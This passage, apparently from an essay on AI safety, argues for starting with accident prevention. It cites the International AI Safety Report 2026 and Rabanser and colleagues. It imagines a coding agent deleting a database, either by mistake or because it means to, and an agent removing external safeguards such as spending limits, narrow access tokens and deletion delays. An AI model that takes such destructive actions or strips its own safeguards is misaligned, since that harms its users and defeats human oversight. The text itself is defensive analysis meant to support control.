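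The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides evidence for taking accidents seriously. It found that methods for improving AI reliability can reduce failures, but that none can yet ensure the level critical work requires. In one study it cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. According to the report, agents will probably do more harm than text-only systems because they can act before anyone reviews what they have done. But the report also says that managing a loss of control could require a lot of preparation, which is a reason to start that work before accidents are under control.

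The most persuasive reason to start with accidents is that people can learn from them. Engineers can count wrong refunds, try a fix and see whether the number falls, which they can't do with a catastrophe that has never happened. A company that can't stop a coding agent from deleting a database by mistake is unlikely to stop a more capable agent that means to delete it.

How much this work helps with wrong goals depends on how it reduces accidents. A spending limit, a narrower access token or a 48-hour delay before a deletion takes effect can limit the harm from either kind of failure if the system can't remove it. Training an agent to make fewer mistakes reduces only the harm from incompetence, and it may make an agent with a wrong goal more effective. Someone who can't estimate the probability of the catastrophe could therefore reasonably start with safeguards outside the system. Rabanser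 and colleagues add a rule for how much an agent may do without such safeguards. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but nobody should let it act alone.
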